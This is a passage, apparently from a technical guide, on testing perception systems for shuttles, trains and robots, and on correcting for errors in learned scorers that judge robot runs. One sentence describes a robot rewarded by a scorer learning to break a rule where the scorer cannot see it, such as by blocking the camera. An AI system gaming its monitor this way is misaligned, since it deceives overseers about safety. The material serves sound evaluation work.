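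### Tests built from triggering conditions

Evaluators can also stage a triggering condition on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for it to occur. Each condition in the failure profile becomes a setting of the test. For the shuttle bus, the sun is low or high, the pedestrian's coat is dark or light, and the pedestrian is partly hidden or in full view. These settings have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of settings:

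| Test | Sun | Coat | Pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Low | Dark | Partly hidden |
| 2 | Low | Light | In full view |
| 3 | High | Dark | In full view |
| 4 | High | Light | Partly hidden |

The saving in tests grows with the number of conditions. With two settings for each of Smajić's 21 factors, eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings. But such a set can miss failures that need three conditions at once. For example, none of the four tests above combines low sun, a dark coat and a pedestrian in full view.

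Evaluators also need to repeat each test. A detector that misses 20% of people under some combination of conditions passes a single run four times out of five, and evaluators need 14 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

The share of failed tests is not the failure rate on the road, because low sun occurs in half of the tests but not in half of all driving. Wiesbrock criticises combinatorial testing for this reason and suggests assigning each existing test to its class in the ODD model and weighting its result by the probability of that class.

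### Both sides of a failure boundary

An entry in a failure profile often includes a limit, such as "misses pedestrians when the sun is below 10°". Evaluators can check whether the limit is accurate by testing just above and just below it. Engineers can calculate which conditions to test if the detector is rule-based, like Depth Clustering, but they have to search for them if it is learned.

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (2025) reports such a search on a virtual test bench for an automated train. The testers enlarged an obstacle step by step. The system grouped the lidar points into an object until the edge length reached almost 2 m, where detection began to flicker. With the default settings, it did not group the points of larger obstacles at all. An evaluator who had tested a small box and assumed that larger ones are easier to detect would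 have missed this failure.

Detection flickers near the limit, so a single run on each side is not enough. Suppose the shuttle's segmenter works with the sun at 20° and fails at 4°. The evaluator tests 12° next, then 8° or 16°, with perhaps 100 different pedestrians each time. Three steps narrow the limit to a range of 2°. This search relies on there being only one boundary, so a few tests well away from it are also worthwhile.

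### Learning a detector's errors and injecting them

Evaluators can only find out which misses are dangerous by running the rest of the vehicle as well, but simulating realistic camera and lidar signals for it takes a lot of computing power. Error injection avoids this by simulating only the mistakes. Piazzoni and colleagues did it as follows:

1. They replayed 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, from the nuScenes driving dataset, through the perception software of Baidu's Apollo. They logged which objects the software reported and compared these with the annotators' labels.
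2. They matched each real object to a reported one up to 10 m away. Real objects without a match counted as missed.
3. They divided the car's surroundings into sectors of 30° and rings 10 m wide, and split each cell by how much of the object was visible.
4. For each cell, they estimated the two probabilities described above, as well as the typical error in distance and direction. Cells with few examples borrowed from their neighbours.
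5. In a simulator, a program took the true list of objects, removed or shifted some of them according to these estimates, and passed the result to Apollo's driving software.
6. They ran each scenario 500 times per sensor setup, plus 250 times without errors for comparison, and recorded how close the car came to the obstacle.

The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within 1 m of a pedestrian or another car, which the researchers consider as severe as a collision.

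| Sensors | Pedestrian steps into the road | Slow car ahead | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Front camera | 99.2% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Camera, lidar and radar | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The camera setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did. It failed because it estimated the pedestrian's position so inaccurately that the driving software didn't recognise the collision course. A test that measured only detection rates would have missed this. The combined scenario was also easier for the camera setup than the scenario with only the pedestrian, because the slow car made the simulated car drive more slowly. Evaluators who test only combinations of triggering conditions can therefore miss a failure that a single condition causes.

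Zero failures in 500 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.6%. The error model can't represent flickers shorter than half a second, because annotators labeled the scenes only twice a second. It changes only real objects and never adds false ones. The 10 m matching rule may also count a detection of something else as a badly placed pedestrian.

Error injection assumes that the learned errors resemble those in the new setting. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. An error profile fitted to 46,469 objects from KITTI, an older driving dataset, predicted that a low-compute detector's recall, the share of objects it finds, would be 0.34 lower than a full detector's. The measured gap in the driving scenarios under study was 0.12, so injecting errors from that profile would overstate the hazards.

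Evaluators also need the runs without perception errors, because planners can crash even when perception is correct. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), two planners that received a perfect list of visible objects succeeded in 89.7% and 56.8% of events. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), a driving model was tested on a benchmark of staged dangerous encounters, and it had detected the other road user in 95.9% of its collisions.

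### Injecting errors set by hand

Evaluators can also choose the errors themselves, which is useful before anyone has measured how the component fails. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) did this for a simulated car crossing a street without traffic lights while five other cars had the right of way. Of 18,356 runs, 8,695 had only ordinary sensor noise, and the other 9,661 also had one of six injected errors, which they call hallucinations. About 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision. The odds of a collision (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were 3.09 times as high with injected errors.

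| Injected error | What the planner receives | Odds of collision compared with no injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed detection | One car is absent from the list | 5.2 times |
| Blind region | All cars in a sector 40° to 60° wide are absent | 4.9 times |
| Angular drift | All cars appear rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.5 times |
| Phantom | The list contains a car that doesn't exist | 2.2 times |
| Latency | The list arrives 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.8 times |
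| Linear drift | All distances to the intersection are wrong by the same factor, up to 100% | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

This ranking is specific to the intersection. Rotating the perceived cars by 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.2, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Altering the third car in the queue cut the odds to a quarter of their value. The results help locate a boundary, since a delay of 0.29 seconds had no significant effect and one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

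The framework's other safety measure, the average minimum distance to the nearest car, is less convincing. Nascimento and colleagues report that injecting errors reduced it from 8.62 m to 7.02 m. In half of the injected runs, the program decided once, at the start, whether to inject the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. Across the five probabilities used, only about 18% of these runs contained an error, yet their average distance was 1.73 m shorter than without injection. If the error-free runs matched the baseline, the runs with errors would have had to come 9.5 m closer, which is impossible from a baseline of 8.62 m. Something other than the injected errors must have differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The collision results make more sense, because the odds of a collision stayed near the baseline when the probability of injection was 1% or 5% and rose 8.5 times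 at 50%.

### Statistical tests for driverless freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) considers freight trains that run at up to 120 km/h with no staff on board. Railway engineers have to limit the detector to at most one false report of a clear track in 10 million hours.

The testers first divide the network's input space, the set of all images it could receive, into classes. Two images that the network labels "obstacle" belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other without changing the network's output. The testers then draw random obstacle images from a large database until they have at least one from every class. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which someone buys random cards until they have the full set. With ten equally common classes, it takes about 29 images on average.

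The dangerous images show real obstacles that the network labels "no obstacle", and they lie outside all of these classes. The researchers assume that a hidden group of such images makes up a certain share of all obstacle images. They then draw enough images that the test would almost certainly include one from this group if it existed. If none turns up, they conclude with a stated confidence that no hidden group of that size exists.

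A longer report on the method, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), argues that evaluators need the classes to justify the claim that the test has covered the whole network. The classes may be necessary for that, but they don't make the test shorter. To have a 95% chance of hitting a hidden group that makes up 0.1% of obstacles, testers must draw about 3,000 independent images, the same number as for the simple bound. The result also depends on the database, because the test can't include obstacles that nobody photographed.

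No test of this kind can reach one failure in 10 million hours for a single network, so Gleirscher and colleagues combine several. Each module has two channels, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and reports an obstacle if either channel does. If each channel misses 4% of obstacles and the misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of cases. The full system has three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. With two obstacles or degraded images per day, the rate of dangerous failures is

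(2 / 24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

which is almost 300 times better than required.

The result depends on the six channels failing independently. Suppose that 1% of obstacles are hard for every channel, such as a dark object in low sun, and that each channel misses half of these. Each channel can still have an average miss rate of 4%. But all six miss a hard obstacle in 1 of 64 cases, which gives a rate of

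(2 / 24) × 0.01 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is 130 times the limit. The researchers propose to check independence by recording which pixels each channel relied on and running a statistical test on the two records. But channels that look at different pixels can still both miss a grey object on grey gravel. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct. If the channels were independent, they would both miss about 16 of 10,000 obstacles, so 100 shared misses would refute independence. Evaluators should count shared misses in the worst slices of the failure profile, where they are most likely.

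### Failures that the profile does not list

If an evaluator tests only night rain, the test can't find failures elsewhere. Suppose people pushing prams make up 0.1% of pedestrians and the detector misses half of them in any weather. The 8,870 random frames from outside night rain would contain about nine prams, and the detector would miss four or five. Those would be about half of all the misses outside night rain, so someone reviewing the misses would probably notice the prams. Evaluators therefore keep part of every test random, even when the profile seems complete. In this example the Neyman rule already assigns 89% of the frames to random sampling outside night rain, but a test made up entirely of staged scenarios has no random frames.

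The random frames also have to come from real driving. If a program draws them from an engineers' model of the ODD, a pram can't appear unless someone put prams in the model.

### Test data used for repairs

After the test, the developers will want the 226 night-rain frames in which the detector missed someone, to use as training data. The detector will then do better on those frames, partly because it has learned something about night rain and partly because it has memorised the images. Scoring it on the same frames again can't show how much of the improvement comes from each. A regulator judging whether a recall's software update fixed the problem faces the same difficulty.

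Test data can lose its value even if nobody trains on it. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a detector, all with a true miss rate of 20%, and keep the one that does best on the same 100 night-rain frames. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best one will have a measured miss rate of about 12.5% by luck. Real versions make similar errors, so the gap between the measured and true rates is usually smaller, but it grows with every version they try.

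Evaluators can protect the test by splitting the data before anyone looks at the results. Developers study and train on one part, and evaluators lock the other away. Evaluators should split by drive or by street to avoid leakage between the two parts. They can report only the miss rate for each slice of the locked part and keep its images private. They should also count how often they use the locked part and replace it with new recordings after a few uses.

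The allocation also has to change after a repair. If retraining cuts the miss rate in night rain from 20% to 2%, the slice's best share of the sample falls from 11% to about 4%. The next test can put more frames in the random share, where most of the remaining misses are.

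## What if the perception model is the measuring instrument?

A learned scorer is a perception model that judges another system's behaviour, like the segmenter that the laboratory in the first section used to check a robot arm's distance from people. Evaluators also use learned scorers to decide whether a robot knocked over a glass or completed its task. Every violation that the scorer misses makes the robot look safer.

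### Checks that read the simulator's state

A simulator stores the position of every object and every contact between them, so it doesn't need a scorer that interprets images. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to score 97 robot tasks. In one task, a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. If the robot simply lifts the can, the bottle falls, yet an ordinary success check passes the run because the can still reaches the plate. The safety check counts the run as a violation if the robot starts to move the can before it is safe to do so.

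A check like this doesn't depend on light or camera angle, but it covers only the conditions someone wrote into it. Each SafeStage task has one safety check. A robot that keeps a hammer away from a pair of glasses, as required, could knock over a cup in the same run without the check recording a violation.

The thresholds in the rules also affect what counts as a violation. Luo and colleagues count a contact if it exceeds 0.1 newtons, about the weight of a 10-gram coin, and lasts several frames. *RedVLA* (2026) checks for damage such as smashed plates with a default threshold of 100 newtons, so a plate that breaks at 60 would count as intact. *WBAG* (2026) measures how far objects move, so a robot that hits a heavy obstacle without shifting it can pass. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) takes its thresholds from safety standards and hardware limits, and applies only the rules that fit each task, so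 that tilting a bottle to put it in a wine rack doesn't count as a violation. A robot can also get a low violation rate by hardly moving, so Luo and colleagues report task success alongside the violation rate.

Real robots have no such stored state. *HazardArena* (2026) scores its simulated runs with simulator checks, but for the real robot an experimenter watches the video of each trial and assigns the trial to one of four categories. A learned scorer is meant to replace that experimenter.

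### Scorers that read images

Some learned scorers locate things and leave the decision to a simple rule. In a factory described in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a neural network uses 3D sensor data to estimate how much of the space around a robot is occupied. The robot stops if more than 0.1% of the inner zone is occupied, and slows to 70% of its speed if only the outer zone exceeds that threshold. The paper calls the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system. The same kind of network could count, after the fact, how often a hand entered the space around the robot.

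The other kind queries a vision-language model directly. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the model two camera views of one moment and asks whether the robot has touched, moved, tilted, toppled, spilled or broken an object it should avoid. The main advantage over a simulator check is that nobody has to define "spilled" in terms of positions and forces. But views of one moment can't show whether an object has moved. Under this prompt, an object the robot should avoid also counts as a failure if it is lying on its side, even if it was like that before the robot started.

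### How well learned scorers agree with people

Scorers tuned to a single scene do well on that scene. *AutoEval* (2025), a system for testing robots with little supervision, tunes a vision-language model on about 1,000 hand-labelled images per scene and accepts it only if it scores above 95% on a held-out test of roughly 100 images. A score of 95 out of 100 is compatible with a true accuracy of 89% to 98%. *RoboJev* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for its scorer on the type of robot arm it was tuned for. Balanced accuracy is the average of the scorer's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing gives 50%. On unfamiliar data the results were mixed, and in one case the untuned starting model ranked outcomes slightly better than the tuned scorer.

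*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested 13 models on judging whether a robot's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of 77%. The test left out larger models such as GPT-5.5, which may do better. Five of the 13 were trained specifically to detect robot failures, and all five scored lower than the general models they came from, though for two the gap was tiny.

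One of these five shows why plain accuracy is a poor guide. RoboFAC-7B's developers had reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored nearly as high. On a balanced sample from the same source, the model labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

The models in FailBench did well when success depended on visible motion, such as which object had moved, and poorly when it depended on contact. On precise assembly tasks, no model exceeded 60%. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, and found that it tended to treat ambiguous images as showing success. In one recording, the gripper drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the model's reasoning still describes the apple as clearly visible in the bowl. They read the reasoning for only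 a small share of the errors and followed no fixed protocol, so this is an impression of one model. But a scorer with this tendency would be dangerous in a safety test, because it would pass unclear runs as safe.

Other scorers err in the opposite direction. *OSCAR* (2026) checked GPT-5 on 100 real robot clips, half of them failures, and GPT-5 matched the human label on 78. It passed 5 of the 50 failures and rejected 17 of the 50 successes. An evaluator needs both error rates because the 78% agreement doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

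These studies measured success at a task. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether models recognise contact itself, using a simulator's contact records as the right answers. Models watched short clips of a robot moving around a home with a person and had to say whether the robot was safe, touching the person, or touching furniture or a wall. The best model result was GPT-5.5's macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the three answers) of 56%, compared with 74% for a human expert. Averaged over all models and inputs, the models recognised 39% of collisions with people and only about 21% of collisions with furniture or walls.

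For software agents, the scorer usually reads logs rather than images. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), an automatic judge agreed with two human annotators on 202 of 210 runs. That figure excludes six runs on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably among the hardest. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer, and annotators confirmed harm in 79.5% of the runs that its automatic evaluator had flagged. The three annotators were unanimous on 70.5% of the cases, so their judgments were uncertain too.

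### Correcting the number of flagged runs

If evaluators know how often a scorer errs, they can correct its count. They need two rates. The hit rate is the share of real violations that the scorer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs that it flags. If v is the true violation rate, then

flagged share = hit rate × v + false-alarm rate × (1 − v)

and solving for v gives

v = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

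Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to machine judges. The correction for CLIP's wrong attribute labels rests on similar algebra. Suppose a scorer has a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and it flags 12% of a robot's runs. Then

v = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) ≈ 9.3%

Now the laboratory repeats the test in smoke. The robot breaks the rule just as often as before, but the scorer's hit rate falls to 0.4. It flags

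0.4 × 9.3% + 0.05 × 90.7% ≈ 8.3%

of the runs. If the evaluators still use the old hit rate, they get (0.083 − 0.05) / 0.75 ≈ 4.4%, about half the true rate. The robot appears to have become safer in smoke, when only the scorer has become worse.

The formula therefore assumes that the two rates apply to the runs under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a judge's rates for another system requires the same assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to an AI judge of scientific reviews, calls the assumption "plausible but untested" for some of its comparisons.

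Even when the rates carry over, evaluators have to estimate them precisely. If the scorer flagged 5 of 100 known safe runs, its actual false-alarm rate could be from about 1.6% to 11%. With 12% of runs flagged and a hit rate of exactly 0.8, the corrected violation rate could be from 1% to 13%. If the scorer flagged 50 of 1,000 safe runs instead, that range would narrow to about 7.4% to 10.8%. The formula also magnifies errors more when the hit rate is low. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the corrected rate by 1.3 points if the hit rate is 0.8, and by 2.9 points if it is 0.4.

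The 79.5% "true positive rate" in the study of computer-use agents is the share of flagged runs that were real violations, so it can't go into the formula. That share changes with the violation rate. For the scorer above, it is 62% when 9.3% of runs are violations and 87% when 30% are.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction agents that reported a violation rate of 0% although it found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. The paper concludes that such a result can't bound the true rate without independent human data. If human review has established that a judge catches 20% of violations, then zero flags in 1,000 independent runs do imply a violation rate below about 1.5%. But that bound doesn't hold if the judge's hit rate was lower in those runs.

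### Prediction-powered inference

Evaluators can also have people label some of the runs from the test itself. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines these few human labels with the scorer's many. The scorer's labels give a first estimate, and the human labels show how far off it is.

Suppose a scorer labels 10,000 runs and flags 12% as violations. People label another 500 runs, picked at random from the same test, and find 47 violations. The scorer flagged 38 of those, plus 23 safe runs, for a total of 61. It overcounted by 14 runs, or 2.8 percentage points, so the estimated violation rate is 12% − 2.8% = 9.2%.

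Evaluators can also give the scorer's labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the general form, which for this case is

estimate = λ × (flagged share of the 10,000) + average of (human label − λ × scorer's label) over the 500

Each label is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe run. With λ = 1 the estimate is the calculation above, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the scorer is biased. *PPI++* (2023) chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, about 0.57 here.

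| Method | Typical error of the estimate | Human labels needed for the same precision without a scorer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 human labels alone | 1.3 points | 500 |
| With the scorer, λ = 1 | 1.2 points | about 620 |
| With the scorer, λ = 0.57 | 1.0 points | about 880 |

So the 10,000 machine labels from this scorer save only about 380 human labels, which is still useful. Treating the machine labels as human ones would be a mistake. In every application in the original 2023 paper, an interval computed from machine predictions alone missed the true value. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs, and notes that studies planned by counting machine labels as human ones are too small.

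Prediction-powered inference doesn't need a constant hit rate, because people measure the scorer's error in the same test. But the labelled runs must be a random sample of the runs that the evaluators want to describe. If people label only clear runs and the test takes place in smoke, the estimate is 8.3% − 2.8% = 5.5%, still far below 9.3%. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) lets evaluators choose runs for labelling strategically instead of by simple random sampling, as long as they account for each run's chance of selection, as with night rain in the previous section.

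The method also treats the human labels as correct, which is doubtful for contact. With only the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, the expert in the collision study recognised contact with furniture and walls no better than GPT-5.5 did, because no camera covered the robot's whole body and light contact leaves no visible trace. A person who reviews the same video as the scorer may miss the same contact.

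### When the scorer and the robot fail on the same images

A robot is most likely to hit a hand that its own detector has missed. If the scorer tends to miss the same hands, it misses the violations the test is meant to find.

Suppose a laboratory tests two robots in 1,000 runs each, with 100 of each robot's runs in smoke. The scorer's hit rate is 0.9 in clear air and 0.2 in smoke. For simplicity, it raises no false alarms.

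| | Violations in clear air | Violations in smoke | True total | Flagged by the scorer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot A | 10 | 40 | 50 | about 17 |
| Robot B | 27 | 3 | 30 | about 25 |

Robot A breaks the rule far more often, but the scorer ranks it as safer because most of its violations happen where the scorer fails. Dividing both counts by one overall hit rate leaves the ranking unchanged. The evaluators need separate hit rates for smoke and clear air, or human labels for both robots.

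The risk is greatest when the robot and the scorer use the same model. *WBAG* compares its method with AEGIS, a safety filter that finds obstacles with the detector Grounding DINO. If a laboratory also scored AEGIS with Grounding DINO, an obstacle the detector missed would be absent from both the filter's map and the scorer's report. *WBAG*'s tests avoid this by measuring how far objects actually moved.

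Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Navasardyan and colleagues measured the overlap between two models' errors by dividing the number of attempts both misjudged by the number at least one misjudged. The average was 0.28, which they take as a sign that models mostly fail on different attempts. But Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma each misjudged about a quarter of the attempts, so their overlap would be only about 0.14 if their errors were unrelated, and the measured value was 0.27. A majority vote of the three best models raised accuracy only from 76% to 78%, at about three times the cost, and reached just 55% on the contact-heavy assembly tasks.

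Training can make a shared failure worse because developers also use scorers to reward robots. A robot rewarded whenever the scorer finds no violation can learn to break the rule when the scorer doesn't detect it, for example when its arm is between the hand and the camera.

### How SAM 3's developers checked masks

Meta needed to check far more masks for SAM 3's training data than people could review alone, so Carion and colleagues trained two verifier models. Both started from Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, and were trained on human decisions about earlier masks. The mask verifier receives an image, a phrase such as "striped cat" and one mask, and rates whether the mask fits the phrase and has a good outline. It gets a wide view with a box around the object and a close-up with the mask, so that small objects remain visible. The exhaustivity verifier receives the image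 with boxes around all accepted objects and checks whether any object matching the phrase is missing. People then correct the cases that fail this second check.

The researchers measured accuracy on examples that several people had reviewed. They set aside one person's answer and took the majority vote of the others as ground truth, so they could score that person and the verifier on the same questions.

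| | Mask fits the phrase and has a good outline | No object is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotator | 75.0% | 81.8% |
| Learned verifier | 77.7% | 81.1% |

The verifiers and a single annotator each disagree with the majority on roughly one example in five. Some of that disagreement probably comes from vague phrases and borderline masks. On food images that neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on, the verifiers cut the average time per image-phrase pair from 50 to 23 seconds.

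Checking for missing objects is closer to what a safety scorer does, but it transfers less well to new domains. In a new domain, the mask verifier usually matched people without further training, while the exhaustivity verifier, which checks for missing objects, was typically worse than people until it had trained on thousands of examples from that domain. A laboratory that wants a verifier to confirm that the masks include every hand should expect to label some of its own images first.

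In Meta's procedure, no person looks again at an image that the exhaustivity verifier wrongly accepts. This gap matters more for safety tests than for training data. The researchers retrained SAM 3 several times on data collected this way, so an object that both the segmenter and the verifier miss can stay unlabelled in each new round.

### Setting up the laboratory around the scorer's weaknesses

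A laboratory can change its cameras and lights much more easily than it can change the scorer, so it should measure the scorer's failure profile before the robot's first run and set up the room accordingly.

Camera placement should depend on what the scorer has to judge. Wang and colleagues compared camera views for both GPT-5.5 and the human expert. The table gives F1 scores for recognising contact, and the share of harmless close encounters in which the scorer wrongly warned of a collision.

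| Scorer and view | Contact with furniture or walls | Contact with a person | False warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head | 34.7 | 61.5 | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.5, two outside cameras added | 43.1 | 72.6 | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.5, only a map of both paths from above | 20.9 | 39.0 | 34.0% |
| Expert, cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head | 34.2 | 77.6 | 46.9% |
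| Expert, two outside cameras added | 60.2 | 88.1 | 22.2% |

Outside cameras helped both, but practice may explain part of the expert's gain, because the expert always did the conditions in the same order. The map more than halved GPT-5.5's false warnings but made it worse at recognising contact, so a laboratory that needs both answers should record both views. A third model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, did not improve with the outside cameras, so each laboratory has to test its own scorer.

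The part of the scene that determines the outcome should also fill more of the picture. When Navasardyan and colleagues had a model crop each video to that part, Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%. The crop corrected 223 judgments and made 160 correct ones wrong. On the assembly tasks, accuracy rose only from 57% to 59%, and a force sensor in the gripper would probably help more there than a better camera. Four of their sources had recorded force or sound, but the benchmark used only the images.

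Markers help if the scorer, like SAM, has trouble separating an object from its background. A bright glove makes a hand easier to outline but also easier for the robot to detect, so the test would measure how the robot behaves around people in bright gloves. Reflective markers that only infrared cameras pick up avoid this problem and also give positions directly. Wang and colleagues used motion-capture data from such markers to check GPT-5.5's estimates of the distance between a real robot and the people around it. The correlation with the measured distance was only 0.24 in one task and 0.44 in the other.

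Lighting raises the same difficulty. In a test of how the robot copes with dim light, the laboratory can't brighten the room for the scorer. It can add infrared lamps and an infrared camera, but the scorer was probably trained on few infrared images, so the evaluators have to measure its hit rate again.

Human reviewers should spend most of their time where the scorer misses the most violations. In the example above, about 2% of unflagged runs in clear air contain a missed violation, compared with 6% in smoke. Reviewers therefore find about three times as many missed violations per hour in unflagged smoke runs as in unflagged clear-air runs. Reviewing only the flagged runs would remove false alarms but would not find any missed violations.

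To measure the hit rate in each condition, the evaluators can stage violations, for example by putting a dummy hand into the work area 100 times in clear air and 100 times in smoke. Staged violations may be easier to detect than real ones. Navasardyan and colleagues built three quarters of their benchmark's failures from attempts that went wrong on their own, partly because real failures are often less conspicuous, as when a peg stops just short of its hole. The evaluators should therefore treat the staged hit rate as probably too high, and lower it if reviewers find more missed violations among the unflagged runs than it implies.

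## How is a failure profile written down?

The laboratory in the last section can measure its scorer's hit rate in clear air and in smoke. The next team can use those numbers only if a document also gives the exact conditions, the model version and the number of trials. ISO, the international standards body, gives car makers detailed guidance on such documents in two texts. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that behave hazardously even though nothing is broken, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends that approach to AI.

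### What ISO 21448 asks for

Under one clause of ISO 21448, engineers have to look for potential functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions in planning algorithms, in sensors and actuators, and in the ways people could foreseeably misuse the system. For the shuttle, they might list a planner that assumes pedestrians never turn back, a camera that overexposes in low sun, and an attendant who stops watching the road because the bus usually brakes by itself. They then estimate whether the vehicle's response to each triggering condition is acceptable. If it isn't, they can change the system, restrict its use or hand control to a person.

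A condition stays on the list even if it is rare. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm, shows this with a function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In its example, the perception software mistakes a similar road beside the motorway for the motorway itself, so the car offers the function and the driver accepts.

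Under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how hard it is to control. Abbaspour and colleagues gave middling ratings for severity and control and a low one for frequency, a combination that requires no special safety measures. Under ISO 21448, engineers don't consider frequency at this step. Because someone could be hurt and the driver might not be able to prevent it, they have to set a limit for the remaining risk and show that the car stays within it. One possible limit is that the car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

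### How ISO/PAS 8800 extends the analysis to AI

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adds a model of where an AI system's insufficiencies come from. For the shuttle, training images filmed mostly in summer (the root cause) could make the segmenter weak in low sun (the insufficiency), so that it misses a person (the error) and the shuttle doesn't brake (the hazard).

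The main change is that engineers now have to analyse the root causes of learned behaviour, including the training data. The ISO document has a separate part on the safety analysis of datasets.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, lists the documents a project has to produce. One of them is in effect a failure profile, which records the AI system's known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space where they occur. Engineers also have to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle if the AI system meets its safety requirements only under some conditions.

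ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't prescribe what an entry should contain. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too widely and change too quickly for detailed requirements, so the document gives principles for arguing that a particular system is safe. Two companies could therefore both follow it and produce very different failure profiles.

The first edition was still current in June 2026, according to ISO. Work began that month on a technical report, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which may add more worked examples. ISO also registered a proposal for a second part on general requirements, but its stage code in March 2026 marked it as abandoned.

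### A stop-sign detector, from requirement to test

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, takes a camera-based stop-sign detector through one round of the process. The starting point is the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this, the car's braking distance and the number of frames it needs to confirm a sign, he derives three requirements:

- The detector finds stop signs on the car's planned path, in the correct place, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 m.
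- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It places each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

Developers can't train a network directly on requirements written in metres and miles, so Hawkins translates them into a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. The detector has to reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and partial covering of the sign.

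A detector can pass the average precision threshold without meeting all three requirements. Suppose it finds 90% of the stop signs, draws perfect boxes around them and never reports a false one. Its average precision for stop signs is 0.90, so it passes, although it misses twice as many signs as the first requirement allows. Hawkins writes that developers have to justify the threshold against all three requirements, but he describes the check only for position.

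Hawkins then sets requirements for the data and checks a collection of about 52,000 images from German roads against them. The team removes signs that don't apply in Britain, merges rare wildlife warnings into one class, and adds synthetic images because the collection has too little heavy rain. Hawkins doesn't mention adding signs that exist only in Britain.

The requirement to include examples of every viable combination of conditions is hard to meet in full. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, so one image of each of the collection's 43 sign classes in each combination would take 74,304 images, more than the whole collection. Some combinations, such as dense fog with strong glare, may not be viable, but the team would still have only one image per sign class for each of the others.

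People who weren't involved in development then build the test set and add difficult cases, such as a partly covered sign in fog and low light. The chosen model kept its mAP of 0.9 until the simulated haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. Hawkins doesn't say how much real fog that represents, so a reader can't tell whether the detector meets the requirement for "high" fog. The detector is also supposed to do no worse in fog than a competent human driver, but he gives no human score.

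### From the documents to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO calls it an assurance argument. Each stage of Hawkins's example supplies part of the argument.

| Stage | What the team writes | Claim it supports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle-level requirements | Operating conditions, image format, the three requirements | A detector that meets these requirements is safe enough for this car |
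| Requirements for the network | mAP threshold and the six features | A network that meets the threshold also meets the vehicle-level requirements |
| Data | Data requirements and the results of checking them | The images represent the conditions on the road |
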